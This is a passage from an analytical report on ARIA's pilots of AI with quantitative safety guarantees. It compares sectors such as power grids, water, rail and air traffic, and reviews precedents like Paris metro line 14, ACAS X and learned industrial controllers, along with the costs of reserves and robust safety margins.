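The teams' announcements for the remaining five pilots describe aims but no findings. Three of these pilots concern decisions that usually allow time for a person to check the AI's work.

Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, announced a project with Nobuko Yoshida's group at Oxford on AI that recommends trial designs. The risk is that a trial fails or gives misleading results because the AI invented a fact or made a biased choice. Lindus expects shorter preparation, lower costs and greater accuracy, but gives no figures.

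Statisticians already calculate the chances of error when they design a clinical trial. Suppose researchers compare a drug with a placebo and accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when none exists. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect half as large as the standard deviation between patients, they need about 63 patients in each group. But if the real effect is only half the size they assumed, the trial will miss it about 71% of the time.

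Clinical trials only partly meet ARIA's condition about known science, because the statistics are well understood but the drug's true effect is unknown before the trial. A proof could still reveal contradictions within a trial plan, such as admission rules that exclude most of the patients the trial needs. Doctors and statisticians can also review the plan before the first patient joins, so the AI doesn't need to act alone.

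Mind Foundry, an AI company, and the engineering consultancy WSP are working on AI agents for ageing infrastructure. In Mind Foundry's *Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure*, the agents forecast how structures will deteriorate and plan their maintenance, and experts moderate the plans. The risk is that a bridge, tunnel or flood defence fails. Mind Foundry puts the cost of maintaining the UK's 100,000 road and rail structures at £1.5 billion a year. If better planning saved 10% of that, a percentage invented for illustration, the saving would be £150 million a year.

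Mind Foundry also reports that WSP cut costs over the life of its assets by 48% with Windward Inspect, a product that speeds up bridge inspections and improves the records. That figure does not come from the ARIA pilot, but it suggests that an operator can save a lot with AI tools while engineers still make the decisions.

A safety limit for bridges must account for how many there are. If each of the 100,000 structures may fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, about ten will fail every year. To reduce that to one failure in ten years, the limit for each structure must be one in a million a year. Evidence that a bridge meets this limit is scarce, because bridges rarely collapse and corrosion inside a beam may be invisible. But deterioration usually takes years, and an engineer who doubts the AI's forecast can inspect the bridge or close it.

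Yoshida and Dave Parker lead Oxford's business-process pilot, which is intended to check AI systems that manage workflows. The University of Oxford says the team will describe each workflow as a probabilistic model and analyse it with PRISM, a set of verification tools. The announcement does not specify a particular decision or estimate its value, but healthcare triage is one of the examples in ARIA's call.

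Suppose an AI sorts hospital referrals. It sends 90% to the right clinic, returns 9% to the doctor for more information and wrongly closes 1%. The returned referrals go through the same process again. If p is the probability that a referral ends up wrongly closed, then

p = 0.01 + 0.09p

so p is about 1.1%. Tools like PRISM do this kind of calculation for models with many more steps. A workflow with a limited number of stages is much easier to verify than a power grid. The weak point is the 1%, because the AI's error rate could change when it receives a different mix of patients. If the AI is unsure, it can pass the referral to a member of staff.

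### Mobile networks and cars

Net AI's pilot dealt with energy use in mobile networks. An AI could save energy by switching off radio equipment when few people are using it. The main harm to bound would be lost coverage, especially for emergency calls. Switching decisions are frequent and spread over many sites, so a person could not approve each one.

Mainstream AI already does some of this work. *Energy Implications of AI for mobile operators* (2026), from the industry's trade association, GSMA, reports energy savings of 5–15% in live deployments and a potential of up to 30%. In a demonstration that VMware publicised, Net AI's software reportedly cut the energy use of a radio access network, which connects phones to the rest of the system, by 50%. This was a supplier's claim about an existing product, not a result of the ARIA pilot. Researchers find such savings hard to compare because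 studies measure them differently and often leave out the energy the AI itself uses.

For a network with an electricity bill of £100 million a year, the gap between current and potential savings is £15–25 million. A guarantee could help close part of this gap only if operators are holding back because they fear outages. GSMA says that AI is difficult to deploy and scale, but the cause could equally be old equipment or poor data.

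The fallback is unusually good because the network can turn everything back on, using some extra electricity, but it must do so early enough to meet rising demand. If equipment takes two minutes to restart and demand can grow by at most 5% of capacity a minute, the monitor has to keep 10% of capacity spare. This rule is simple to check, but it depends on the limit on demand growth being right, and a crowd leaving a stadium might exceed that limit.

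Driving is much harder to model. The University of York received £460,000 for SAFER-ADS, which examines how frontier AI could safely be part of a fully automated driving system. According to the University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), the researchers planned to work in simulation and extend existing safety assurance methods from narrow components, such as object classifiers, to AI with a broader role in driving. The harm to be avoided is a collision, and the announcement doesn't estimate the economic value.

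The team also planned a safety case that would fit existing car standards. Such a case need not include a quantitative guarantee. This may be sensible for cars, since a proof would need a believable model of pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers.

In cars, AI with quantitative safety guarantees also faces strong competition from mainstream AI, since Waymo built its safety record without such a guarantee. Unreliability still keeps driverless cars out of many places, but it is harder to argue that they need a mathematical proof before anyone will use them. A car can often pull over when its main controller fails, though stopping in a tunnel or a fast lane is also dangerous.

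### Why ARIA dropped the second phase

ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. It cancelled the second phase because it concluded that rapid progress had proved this assumption wrong, and it shifted its main effort to cybersecurity. The pilots' results had little to do with the decision, and ARIA let the existing pilots run to their scheduled end.

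ARIA's new focus is cybersecurity, a field it deliberately left out in 2024. The original call described verified software as highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper, but excluded it because AI researchers already thought it possible and valuable. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, compared with the £13.6 million it had planned for both phases of the original applications work.

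The cancellation meant that nobody built the products that could have tested the economic value of guarantees in physical infrastructure, but it is not evidence that the guarantees failed there. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport, telecoms and supply chains as the tools mature, and has raised the possibility of another call for applications in 2027.

### Water, rail and air traffic

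ARIA named water systems, railway signals and airspace control as possible applications in 2024, but none of the nine pilots covered them. All three already have controllers to compare an AI against, and engineers could start with one pump, one junction or one block of airspace. ARIA did not estimate the value of each one separately. Ammann's 2026 list includes water operations under control systems, and signalling and airspace management under decision support and optimisation.

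In water treatment, an AI could control pumps and chemical doses, and a failure could send unsafe water to homes. The flow of water and the chemistry of common treatments are well understood. Wastewater treatment is harder to model because many treatment plants rely on living microbes.

Storage tanks give the operator time to correct a mistake. Suppose a well-mixed tank holds four hours' supply, with chlorine at 1 milligram per litre. A faulty dosing pump raises the incoming level to 11, and the safety limit is 5. After t hours, the level in the tank is

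C = 1 + 10(1 − e^(−t/4))

It reaches 5 after about two hours. A monitor that measures the incoming water every minute has plenty of time to stop the pump and close a valve, and the backup can be as simple as a fixed dose. But an operator would also have time to respond to an alarm, so autonomous control may add less than it would on a grid.

Railway signalling has the clearest rules. A computer can represent which sections of track are occupied and which way the points are set without modelling much human behaviour. A train needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed and a its braking rate. At 40 metres per second and a braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, this is about 1.14 kilometres. If the signals always leave more than that between trains, an AI can choose any order for the trains without causing a rear-end collision, as long as the brakes work as assumed.

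Existing signalling enforces this kind of separation. An AI that reduces delays can run on top of it, and the operator would need to prove little or nothing about the AI to show that trains won't collide. A guarantee might instead cover the risk of overcrowded platforms or of passengers being stranded in a hot tunnel. Stopping every train is a good fallback for a few minutes but not for several hours.

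Air traffic control differs mainly because aircraft can't stop. Engineers can predict how aircraft move quite well over a few minutes, but storms and pilots' responses are harder to predict. Two aircraft heading towards each other, each flying at 250 metres a second, would close a gap of 9.3 kilometres in about 19 seconds. With 50 aircraft in one block of airspace, there are 1,225 pairs to keep apart.

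If an autonomous air traffic controller failed, a backup would have to keep aircraft separated until people could take over, and they might need several minutes to understand the situation. More space between aircraft would help, but it would reduce the number of flights, which the AI is meant to increase. Advising on the order of arrivals looks like a more realistic first use, because a human controller can reject the advice.

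### How the sectors compare

The ranking below is a judgement about where autonomous control under a guarantee looks most promising. It gives the most weight to documented value and usable models, then to whether the sector has a safe fallback. Severe consequences of failure make a guarantee more valuable but also require a stricter limit, so severity alone does not change a sector's rank.

Electricity ranks first because its costs are large and well documented, its physics is known, and some decisions must be made faster than people can make them. Mobile networks have a better fallback, but mainstream AI already provides part of the value. Water and rail would rank higher if there were firm estimates of what better control could save. Driving is an enormous market, but it is a weaker candidate because models of human behaviour are poor and mainstream AI is a strong competitor.

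| Rank and sector | Value | Available models | Severity of failure | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Electricity | High: balancing cost £3.09 billion in 2025/26, though AI could save only part | Good for equipment, weaker for customers | Very high: deaths and billions in losses | Partial: a backup must keep balancing the grid |
| 2. Mobile networks | Medium: up to 30% of energy, of which AI already saves 5–15% | Fairly good: demand is measurable, but crowds can surprise | Medium to high: lost emergency calls | Strong: turn the equipment back on |
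| 3. Medicine supply | High: $35 billion a year in temperature losses, though AI could prevent only part | Mixed: the logic is clear but data are poor | High: patients miss treatment | Good: staff can take over and use spare stock |
| 4. Drug manufacturing | Medium to high: HASH cites 10% more yield | Mixed: living cells vary | High if a bad batch reaches patients | Good: discard the batch, unless the drug is scarce |
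| 5. Water treatment | Uncertain: no separate estimate | Good for drinking water, weaker for wastewater | High: one fault can affect many homes | Good: tanks buy time and a fixed dose can take over |
| 6. Rail signalling | Uncertain: gains come mainly from fewer delays | Very good: clear rules and limited human behaviour | Very high, but existing signals prevent most collisions | Good for short periods: stop the trains |
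| 7. Air traffic control | Uncertain: more flights and less fuel | Good over minutes, weaker in storms | Very high: hundreds of deaths | Weak: aircraft must keep flying |
| 8. Automated driving | High potential, but mainstream AI can earn much of it | Weak: other road users are hard to predict | High, but usually few deaths per crash | Partial: pull over where it is safe |
| 9. Ageing infrastructure | Medium: a share of £1.5 billion a year | Weak: damage is hidden and failures are rare | High: a collapse can kill many people | Good: inspect or close the structure |
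| 10. Clinical trial design | Uncertain: no figures from the pilot | Good statistics, unknown drug effects | Medium to high: harm to patients or a misleading result | Good: experts review the plan first |
| 11. Business processes | Uncertain: depends on the process | Good: a limited number of stages | Usually low, higher in healthcare | Good: pass the case to a person |

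## Where has automated control already been trusted, and on what evidence?

Some operators already let software make decisions without a person approving each one. The safety software on a driverless Paris metro line came with a mathematical proof. A chemical plant in Japan and a group of South Korean waterworks put learned controllers into service without such a proof, relying on trials and conventional engineering. Other operators may therefore see no reason to pay for a guarantee.

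### The driverless metro

Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since October 1998. Its control software manages the traffic, including any trains that staff drive by hand. Matra Transport International, which built the system for the Paris transport operator RATP, wrote the safety-critical parts with the B method, a way of developing a program and its proof together.

The programmer starts with a short abstract description of the system and a property, called an invariant, that must always hold. In a much simplified metro, the description might record which trains have permission to be in each section of track, and the invariant might be that no section is assigned to two trains at once. One operation assigns a section to a train only if the section is free. The programmer has to prove that if the invariant holds before this operation, it also holds afterwards. That is easy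 here, because the free section goes from no trains to one and the other sections don't change. Once every operation has such a proof, no sequence of operations can break the invariant.

The programmer then adds detail, for instance by replacing the abstract record with a table in the computer's memory, and proves that each operation on the table does only what the abstract version allows. After enough of these steps, a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. For line 14, more than 110,000 lines of B became 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. According to the toolmakers, nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, either in tests or in service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the software still protects the line after its recent extension. CLEARSY sells the B method's tools, so it has an interest in reporting success, but more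 than 25 years of public service is good evidence.

A correct program can still go wrong on a faulty processor. Line 14 therefore uses a Vital Coded Processor, which attaches a check code to the values it calculates. A random fault would go undetected only if it happened to produce a matching code. With a 40-bit code, for example, the chance of that is about one in a trillion. This probability applies to hardware faults, not to the proof that the software is correct. That proof also depends on correct information about the trains. If a faulty sensor misses a train, the program can assign that train's section of track to another train without breaking the invariant.

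The B proof covered far more than the five variables that Kong and colleagues handled with their neural certificates, because engineers wrote every rule themselves in a form they could prove, rather than having the software learn its behaviour from data.

### Collision avoidance in the air

Aircraft have a last defence against mid-air collisions in case nobody notices a conflict early enough. Engineers developed the first onboard version, TCAS, in the 1970s, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has since developed a newer family called ACAS X. Both advise the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The pilot has only seconds to respond but still flies the manoeuvre, so both systems are decision support.

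A computer calculated the logic of ACAS X from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. The designers gave a collision a very high cost and an unnecessary alert a low one. The computer then worked backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest, using

J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, a is a possible advisory, c is its immediate cost, and s′ is the situation a moment later. J(s) is the lowest expected cost from s onwards.

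Suppose an alert carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 1,000. If waiting leaves a 0.5% chance of collision and an immediate climb leaves 0.01%, the expected penalty is 5 for waiting and 1.1 for climbing, including the alert, so the system advises a climb. Earlier in the encounter, waiting might leave only a 0.05% chance of collision. The expected penalty for waiting would then be 0.5, less than the penalty for an alert, so the system gives no alert.

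This calculation finds the best advisory for the chosen model and costs, but it doesn't show that the advisory is safe enough. Developers can estimate the remaining risk by simulating many encounters. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) also mentions an analysis of ACAS X that used probabilistic verification, which can calculate such risks within a model instead of estimating them from samples.

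*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates a safety theorem that other researchers proved. Its version uses a test L, which an advisory passes if following it will keep the aircraft apart without any further advisory. In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory that passes L or keeps the current one, the pilot accelerates, and both aircraft move. If the first advisory passes L, the aircraft cannot collide, no matter how many times the cycle repeats.

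The theorem depends on assumptions, including how quickly the pilot reacts. Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 20 seconds from their closest approach, and one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 8 metres per second. Reaching that rate takes 4 seconds and gains 16 metres. A pilot who reacts after 5 seconds has 11 seconds left at the full rate and gains 104 metres in all. One who reacts after 10 seconds gains 64 metres. If safety requires 100 metres, the advisory passes L for the first pilot and fails for the second.

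The theorem also covers only advisories that pass the test. The computer chose the actual advisories by minimising expected cost, so somebody still has to check them against L. The two pilots may also react to the same danger in ways that interfere with each other, so *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the proofs to games in which the pilots are separate players.

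ACAS X comes closer than the metro to what ARIA proposed, because its logic is optimised and its makers used a probabilistic model. But the theorem is an absolute claim that holds under stated assumptions, and the probabilities come from a separate analysis. A quantitative safety guarantee would have to combine the theorem with the probabilities.

### Data centres and other buildings

Google's AI for cooling data centres began as decision support in 2016. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the savings at around 40% of cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers later criticised that claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

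*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by 2018 the AI controlled the cooling equipment directly. The data-centre staff had asked for this because carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Here, decision support did not capture the full benefit, even though a person had time to review each decision.

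Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of possible actions. The software discards low-confidence actions and any that break the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a separate set of limits. If the AI still breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and staff can return to the old rules at any time.

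Google reported that cooling efficiency was 12% better at launch, and around 30% better nine months later, than the same equipment had achieved before AI control. This comparison can't fully separate the AI's contribution from changes in weather, equipment or maintenance. Google also accepted smaller savings in return for safety by keeping the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, though the system still had no proof of safety.

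*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence from experiments run with the building-controls company Trane at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's existing rules controlled the chillers on alternate days for three months. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so they were not a weak baseline. The comparison left out the first two hours after each handover and matched hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. AI control used 9% less energy than the rules on the campus and 13% less in the complex.

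*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these two trials as reinforcement learning in practice but leaves out Google's data centres because no public primary source shows that they used it. But the trials were short experiments, and the AI saved less when the weather was hot and the chillers were near full capacity.

The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The software could guarantee the limits on actions by discarding any action outside them. For the readings, it had to predict what would happen, and it kept an action only if

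μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the predicted reading, σ is the disagreement among several neural networks, α is a chosen margin and u is the limit. Suppose water must stay at or below 8°C, the prediction is 7.2°C and σ is 0.5°C. With α at 1 the action passes, at 7.7°C, but with α at 2 it fails, at 8.2°C.

This resembles a guarantee that holds "given M", since the readings stay within their limits if the predictions are right. But it gives no probability of harm, because the neural networks can agree and all be wrong. In the live test, the AI and Trane's rules sometimes broke the limits, at comparable rates. Some limits were too tight. Facility managers could recognise a bad situation but found it hard to write down every rule in advance. Some combinations of rules left no permitted action.

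The developers also retrained the AI's neural networks every day, so a certificate for one day's networks would not have covered the next day's. A fixed limit on the commands still applied after each retraining.

### A distillation column

ENEOS Materials has used a learned controller at its chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years. The controller runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional controllers had not been able to do.

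Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the supplier Yokogawa sponsored, describes how ENEOS gave an AI control of a distillation column's valves. Engineers trained the AI on a simulator built from plant data and reviewed its behaviour. For six months, it only made recommendations, which operators entered by hand if they agreed. ENEOS then let it control the valves directly, starting with 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022. During that time, nobody had to take over and the column made no substandard product.

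Yokogawa (2023) announced the AI's formal adoption after nearly a year of field testing, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The two companies report 40% less steam and carbon dioxide than under manual control. This reduction is relative to the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. The comparison also doesn't show how much a better conventional controller could have saved.

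By the 3/t rule, 840 hours without a failure supports a claim of at most one failure every 280 hours, or about 12 days. Four years without a failure, roughly what ENEOS reports, would support a claim of at most one every 16 months. That rate is still nearly nine times the maximum allowed for SIL 1, the lowest safety level.

ENEOS could accept such weak statistical evidence because it did not rely on the AI for safety. Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit what the AI may do, and the plant kept its alarms and its interlocks, devices that automatically block an action or stop equipment when a reading becomes dangerous.

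### The Korean waterworks

K-water, a South Korean public water company, uses AI to run treatment plants that supply homes. The first, at Hwaseong, can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes AI control of all eight treatment processes, from the inlet valves to chlorine and ozone. The software updates its predictions every one to five minutes.

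Among other tasks, the plant's AI sets the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together and settle. When operators relied on laboratory tests, they took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. The AI sorts incoming water into ten types, such as muddy water after heavy rain, and predicts the right dose for each. A report by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in dosing as minimal, though the plant still has 25 employees working in shifts.

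Published figures for the savings differ. *AI Water Treatment Plant*, on K-water's own website, gives the lowest. The World Economic Forum's *Factories of the Future Show How to Apply AI to Benefit People* (2023) gives higher figures, as does *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from the Blue Dot Network, which certifies infrastructure projects.

| Source | Chemicals | Electricity | Labour efficiency |
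|---|---|---|---|
| K-water | Cost down more than 4% | Cost down more than 5% | No figure |
| World Economic Forum | Use down 19% | Use down 10% | Up 42% |
| Blue Dot Network | Use down 14% | Use down 10% | Up 78% |

The difference between measuring cost and measuring use probably doesn't fully explain the gap. None of the three gives a baseline or a period, so the lowest figures are the safest to use.

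The pilot and the expansion to 43 plants cost $34.6 million, and K-water puts the savings at $6.79 million a year, which would repay the cost in about five years. Blue Dot Network describes nearly identical savings as a projection. Shin attributes the largest part, $3.15 million, to predictive maintenance, in which software raises an alarm and people make the repair. Autonomous operation saves $1.94 million on chemicals and disinfection, or about $45,000 per plant a year. With savings that small, a safety proof would have to be cheap or cover many plants at once.

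Shin reported in October 2025 that the system was in place at all 43 plants. An international standard based on it, ISO 25288, has reached the final approval stage, according to Blue Dot Network. Shin does not describe any dosing limits or backup controller. The plants presumably have both, and these safeguards matter more here than in a cooling system because a wrong dose could affect a whole town.

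### Proof compared with interlocks

| System | What the automation does | Evidence before use | Reported gain | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris line 14 | Controls train movements | Proof of the safety software, coded hardware, tests | Driverless service since 1998 | The trains stop |
| ACAS X | Advises pilots to climb or descend | Model-based optimisation, simulation, proofs under assumptions | Collisions avoided, no figure | The pilots must see and avoid each other |
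| Google data centres | Sets cooling equipment | About two years of recommendations | Around 30% against past performance (Google's figure) | The old rules take over |
| Trane buildings | Sets chillers | Past data, tests of the model, experts' limits | 9% and 13% against tuned rules | Trane's rules take over |
| ENEOS column | Moves two valves | Simulator, six months of review, 35-day trial | 40% less steam than manual control (companies' figure) | Interlocks and operators take over |
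| K-water plants | Runs eight treatment processes | Up to three years of plant data, a pilot | $6.79 million a year (K-water's figure) | Staff take over |

None of the four learned controllers had a published bound on the probability of a dangerous decision. An interlock can make such a bound unnecessary, because the accident rate is the rate of dangerous decisions multiplied by the share that the interlock misses.

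Suppose the ENEOS controller made 0.75 dangerous mistakes a year, the highest rate still plausible after four years without one, and its interlocks failed to stop one in 1,000 of them. An accident would then happen about once in 1,300 years. To make accidents ten times rarer, the company could prove that the AI makes dangerous mistakes ten times less often, or it could buy interlocks that fail ten times less often. Engineers have decades of experience with interlocks and can test them without understanding the neural network.

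This is a serious objection to the claim that operators need a proof about the AI. The interlock itself puts a numerical limit on the harm, as long as its sensors detect the danger in time and whatever causes the AI to err does not also disable the interlock.

It also needs a safe state to move to. A distillation column can shut down, and a cooling plant can return to its old rules. But suppose each of the 300 batteries on the regional grid is supplying 5 megawatts when the frequency drops. An interlock that disconnected them all would remove 1,500 megawatts just when the grid needed the power, more than was lost when the cable failed in EDF's scenario. The batteries therefore need a backup controller that keeps them working.

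Learned controllers have succeeded in some settings where failure could do serious harm. Most failures in a cooling plant or a distillation column cost money, not lives, but unsafe drinking water from a treatment plant could make thousands of people ill. In all three settings, alarms and staff have time to catch mistakes. With robotaxis, there is much less time, but each mistake endangers only a few people. On a power grid, a sudden fault can spread to millions of customers within seconds.

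The published cases probably also give too favourable a picture. ENEOS chose a process with a clear goal and useful data, and suppliers have little reason to publicise failed trials.

Even on the grid, fixed limits could provide much of the protection, because the AI decides how much energy to hold over minutes and hours. "Never go below 300 megawatt-hours" is the kind of limit ENEOS and Google used, and engineers could set it from experience with a generous margin. A proof might show that 250 is enough. The operator could then sell another 50 megawatt-hours each evening, worth about £1.8 million a year at a profit of £100 per megawatt-hour. The proof might instead show that the grid needs 350. The operator would then lose the same amount, but it would learn that its reserve was too small before a power station tripped.

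## What does the guarantee cost, and when is it worth paying?

To get a guarantee, an operator bears the cost of modelling and proof work and the cost of running the system more conservatively. The second cost depends on how rare a failure must be and on what the proof may assume about rare events.

### Reserve, and what the proof may assume

Suppose an operator forecasts demand for the next hour and buys reserve in case the forecast is too low. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 500 megawatts. If they follow a normal distribution, the reserve that keeps the chance of a shortfall at p is

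R = z × 500 MW

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability p. For a 1% risk, z is 2.33 and the operator needs about 1,160 megawatts. For one in a million, z is 4.75 and the reserve is about 2,380 megawatts. The risk falls by a factor of 10,000 while the reserve only doubles.

This is a good bargain, but it depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. A cautious modeller might assume only the mean and the standard deviation. Cantelli's inequality covers every distribution that has them:

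P(error ≥ k standard deviations) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

Setting the right-hand side to 1% gives k = √99, or about 9.95, so the operator needs about 4,970 megawatts for the 1% target alone. A middle course is to assume that errors are symmetric and that small ones are more common than large ones. If the modeller can defend that assumption, Gauss's inequality lowers the figure to about 2,360 megawatts.

The costs below assume an invented price of £5 for each megawatt of reserve held for an hour.

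| Assumption about forecast errors | Target | Reserve | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1% | 1,160 MW | £51 million |
| Normal distribution | One in a million | 2,380 MW | £104 million |
| Symmetric, with a single peak | 1% | 2,360 MW | £103 million |
| Only the mean and standard deviation | 1% | 4,970 MW | £218 million |
| Only the mean and standard deviation | One in a million | 500,000 MW | Impossible |

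The figure in the last row is around ten times Britain's peak demand. At the 1% target, dropping the assumption of a normal distribution more than quadruples the cost, a larger increase than keeping the assumption and making the target 10,000 times stricter. So a regulator who negotiates only over the target leaves out at least half of what determines the cost.

Ten years of records are enough to check the normal distribution at the looser target. They cover 87,600 hours, and the error should exceed the 1% level in about 880 of them. At the one-in-a-million level, the operator should expect only 0.09 such hours in ten years, so the records would probably look the same even if the normal distribution were badly wrong at that level.

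The price of reserve also rises when supply is scarce, so an average price understates what a strict target costs on the days when the target matters. Eastern Eye's *Why did Britain's grid operator make a rare call for extra power* describes a Monday morning when NESO forecast a margin up to 1,388 megawatts short of what it wanted, after days of weak wind across Europe. According to the energy consultant Kathryn Porter, NESO had paid £2,500 per megawatt-hour for some imports the previous Friday. At that price, supplying the 1,210-megawatt difference between the two normal targets would cost about £3 million an hour.

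A loose proof adds to the cost because the operator must hold more reserve. Suppose the verifier can only prove a bound ten times the true probability in the model. To certify 1%, the operator must then hold enough reserve for a true risk of 0.1%, which is about 1,550 megawatts under the normal distribution. The extra 380 megawatts do reduce risk, but by more than the 1% target requires.

### The price of robustness

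*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) gives operators a way to choose how much protection they want without knowing the full probability distribution. The method applies to a limit that depends on n uncertain quantities, each of which can differ from its expected value by at most a known amount. The planner picks a number Γ and protects against any Γ of them deviating by their maximum amounts at once. Γ can range from zero, which gives no protection, to n, which protects against the worst case.

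If the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability of breaking the limit is at most

e^(−Γ²/2n)

If each of the 300 batteries on the regional grid may deliver up to 1 megawatt more or less than its schedule, protection against the worst case requires 300 megawatts of spare capacity. For a 1% risk, the formula gives a Γ of about 53, so about 53 megawatts are enough. For a one-in-a-million risk, the operator needs 91 megawatts. Both amounts are well below 300 because independent errors almost never all go in the same direction.

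In one of the paper's examples, a planner fills a container with the most valuable of 200 items whose weights are uncertain. Full protection against overloading reduced the value of the load by 5.5%, while accepting a 0.57% risk of overloading reduced it by only about 1.5%. Later researchers found tighter bounds by using what is known about the distributions, which reduces the loss of value further.

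The 53-megawatt figure depends largely on the batteries failing independently. If all 300 run the same software, one bug could make every battery deliver 1 megawatt too little in the same minute, and the operator would need the full 300 megawatts. A cold night that weakens all the batteries would have a similar but smaller effect. To choose a figure between 53 and 300, the operator has to examine what the batteries have in common.

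Power engineers apply the same idea to transmission lines under the name of chance-constrained power flow. The computer schedules power stations at the lowest cost, subject to

expected flow + z × standard deviation ≤ line limit

for each line. Suppose a line has a limit of 1,000 megawatts and the flow forecast has a standard deviation of 50. Under the normal distribution, the operator must keep 116 megawatts free for a 1% risk and 238 for one in a million. Under Cantelli's inequality, 1% requires 497. The margin costs nothing while the line has room. When the line is full, each megawatt-hour that has to come from somewhere else costs about £153 at the March 2026 prices, so over 1,000 full hours a year the three margins cost about £18 million, £36 million and £76 million.

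In *Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2014) found in simulations of real grids that ordinary scheduling often overloads lines when wind output fluctuates. Their chance-constrained scheduling method solved a model of the Polish network with 2,746 connection points in about 20 seconds on a laptop. It can handle a far larger system than anyone has verified with a neural certificate because its model is simple and treats each schedule separately. The model leaves out what the grid does in the seconds after a fault.

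### What Britain pays to contain frequency risk

Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, already weighs the risk of rare failures against the cost of preventing them. After a disturbance in August 2019 cut off more than a million customers, the industry's security standard began to require a regular Frequency Risk and Control Report. In the report, NESO estimates how often large frequency deviations would happen under different policies and what each policy would cost. It then recommends a balance between risk and cost, which the regulator, Ofgem, accepts or rejects.

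The latest report concerns inertia, the energy stored in the spinning parts of generators and other large machines. When a power station trips, this energy slows the fall in frequency. The initial rate of fall, in hertz per second, is

50 × ΔP / 2E

where ΔP is the lost power in gigawatts and E is the inertia in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s). NESO wants to keep the rate at or below 0.5 hertz per second after a loss of 1.8 gigawatts, which requires 90 GVA·s. The lost unit would take about 12 GVA·s with it, so the system needs 102 beforehand. If the market doesn't supply enough, NESO pays gas plants to run and wind farms to reduce their output.

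NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) compared four minimum levels.

| Minimum inertia | Cost of frequency controls per year | Frequency falls below 49.2 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 140 GVA·s (until 2024) | £524 million | Once in 7.40 years |
| 120 GVA·s | £266 million | Once in 7.28 years |
| 110 GVA·s | £198 million | Once in 7.25 years |
| 102 GVA·s (recommended) | £170 million | Once in 7.24 years |

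The strictest inertia rule costs £354 million a year more than the loosest and changes the modelled risk by about 2%. Fast response from batteries can do most of what the extra inertia did. In NESO's model, the additional response needed to lower the minimum from 120 to 102 GVA·s costs about £22,000 a year. The old minimum was sensible before there were enough batteries, but keeping it afterwards would have added cost and almost no safety.

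Spending a little more on the batteries, however, reduces the risk a lot at first. The right-hand column below shows the cost of each additional 100 megawatts divided by the number of falls below 49.2 Hz it prevents. The figures are approximate because NESO rounds the intervals.

| Extra fast response | Extra cost per year | Below 49.2 Hz | Below 48.8 Hz | Cost per fall below 49.2 Hz prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
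| None | £0 | Once in 7 years | Once in 26 years | |
| 100 MW | £1.61 million | Once in 13 years | Once in 29 years | £26 million |
| 200 MW | £3.23 million | Once in 23 years | Once in 30 years | £48 million |
| 300 MW | £4.84 million | Once in 28 years | Once in 31 years | £210 million |
| 400 MW | £6.45 million | Once in 30 years | Once in 32 years | £680 million |

NESO recommended 200 megawatts, beyond which the cost per prevented event jumps. With that included, frequency control costs about £173 million a year. A fall below 49.2 Hz doesn't in itself disconnect customers, because automatic disconnection starts at 48.8 Hz. Preventing one fall to 48.8 Hz with the same 200 megawatts costs roughly £600 million, so the purchase looks like much better value against moderate disturbances than against blackouts.

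Another option, covering every combination in which two generating units fail together, removes both risks in the model for £20 million a year. NESO rejected it because it would at times need up to 3 gigawatts of fast response. The market can't supply that much, and trying to buy it would raise prices. The £20 million figure is based on today's prices, so complete protection would probably cost more.

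### How much of the risk figure is assumption?

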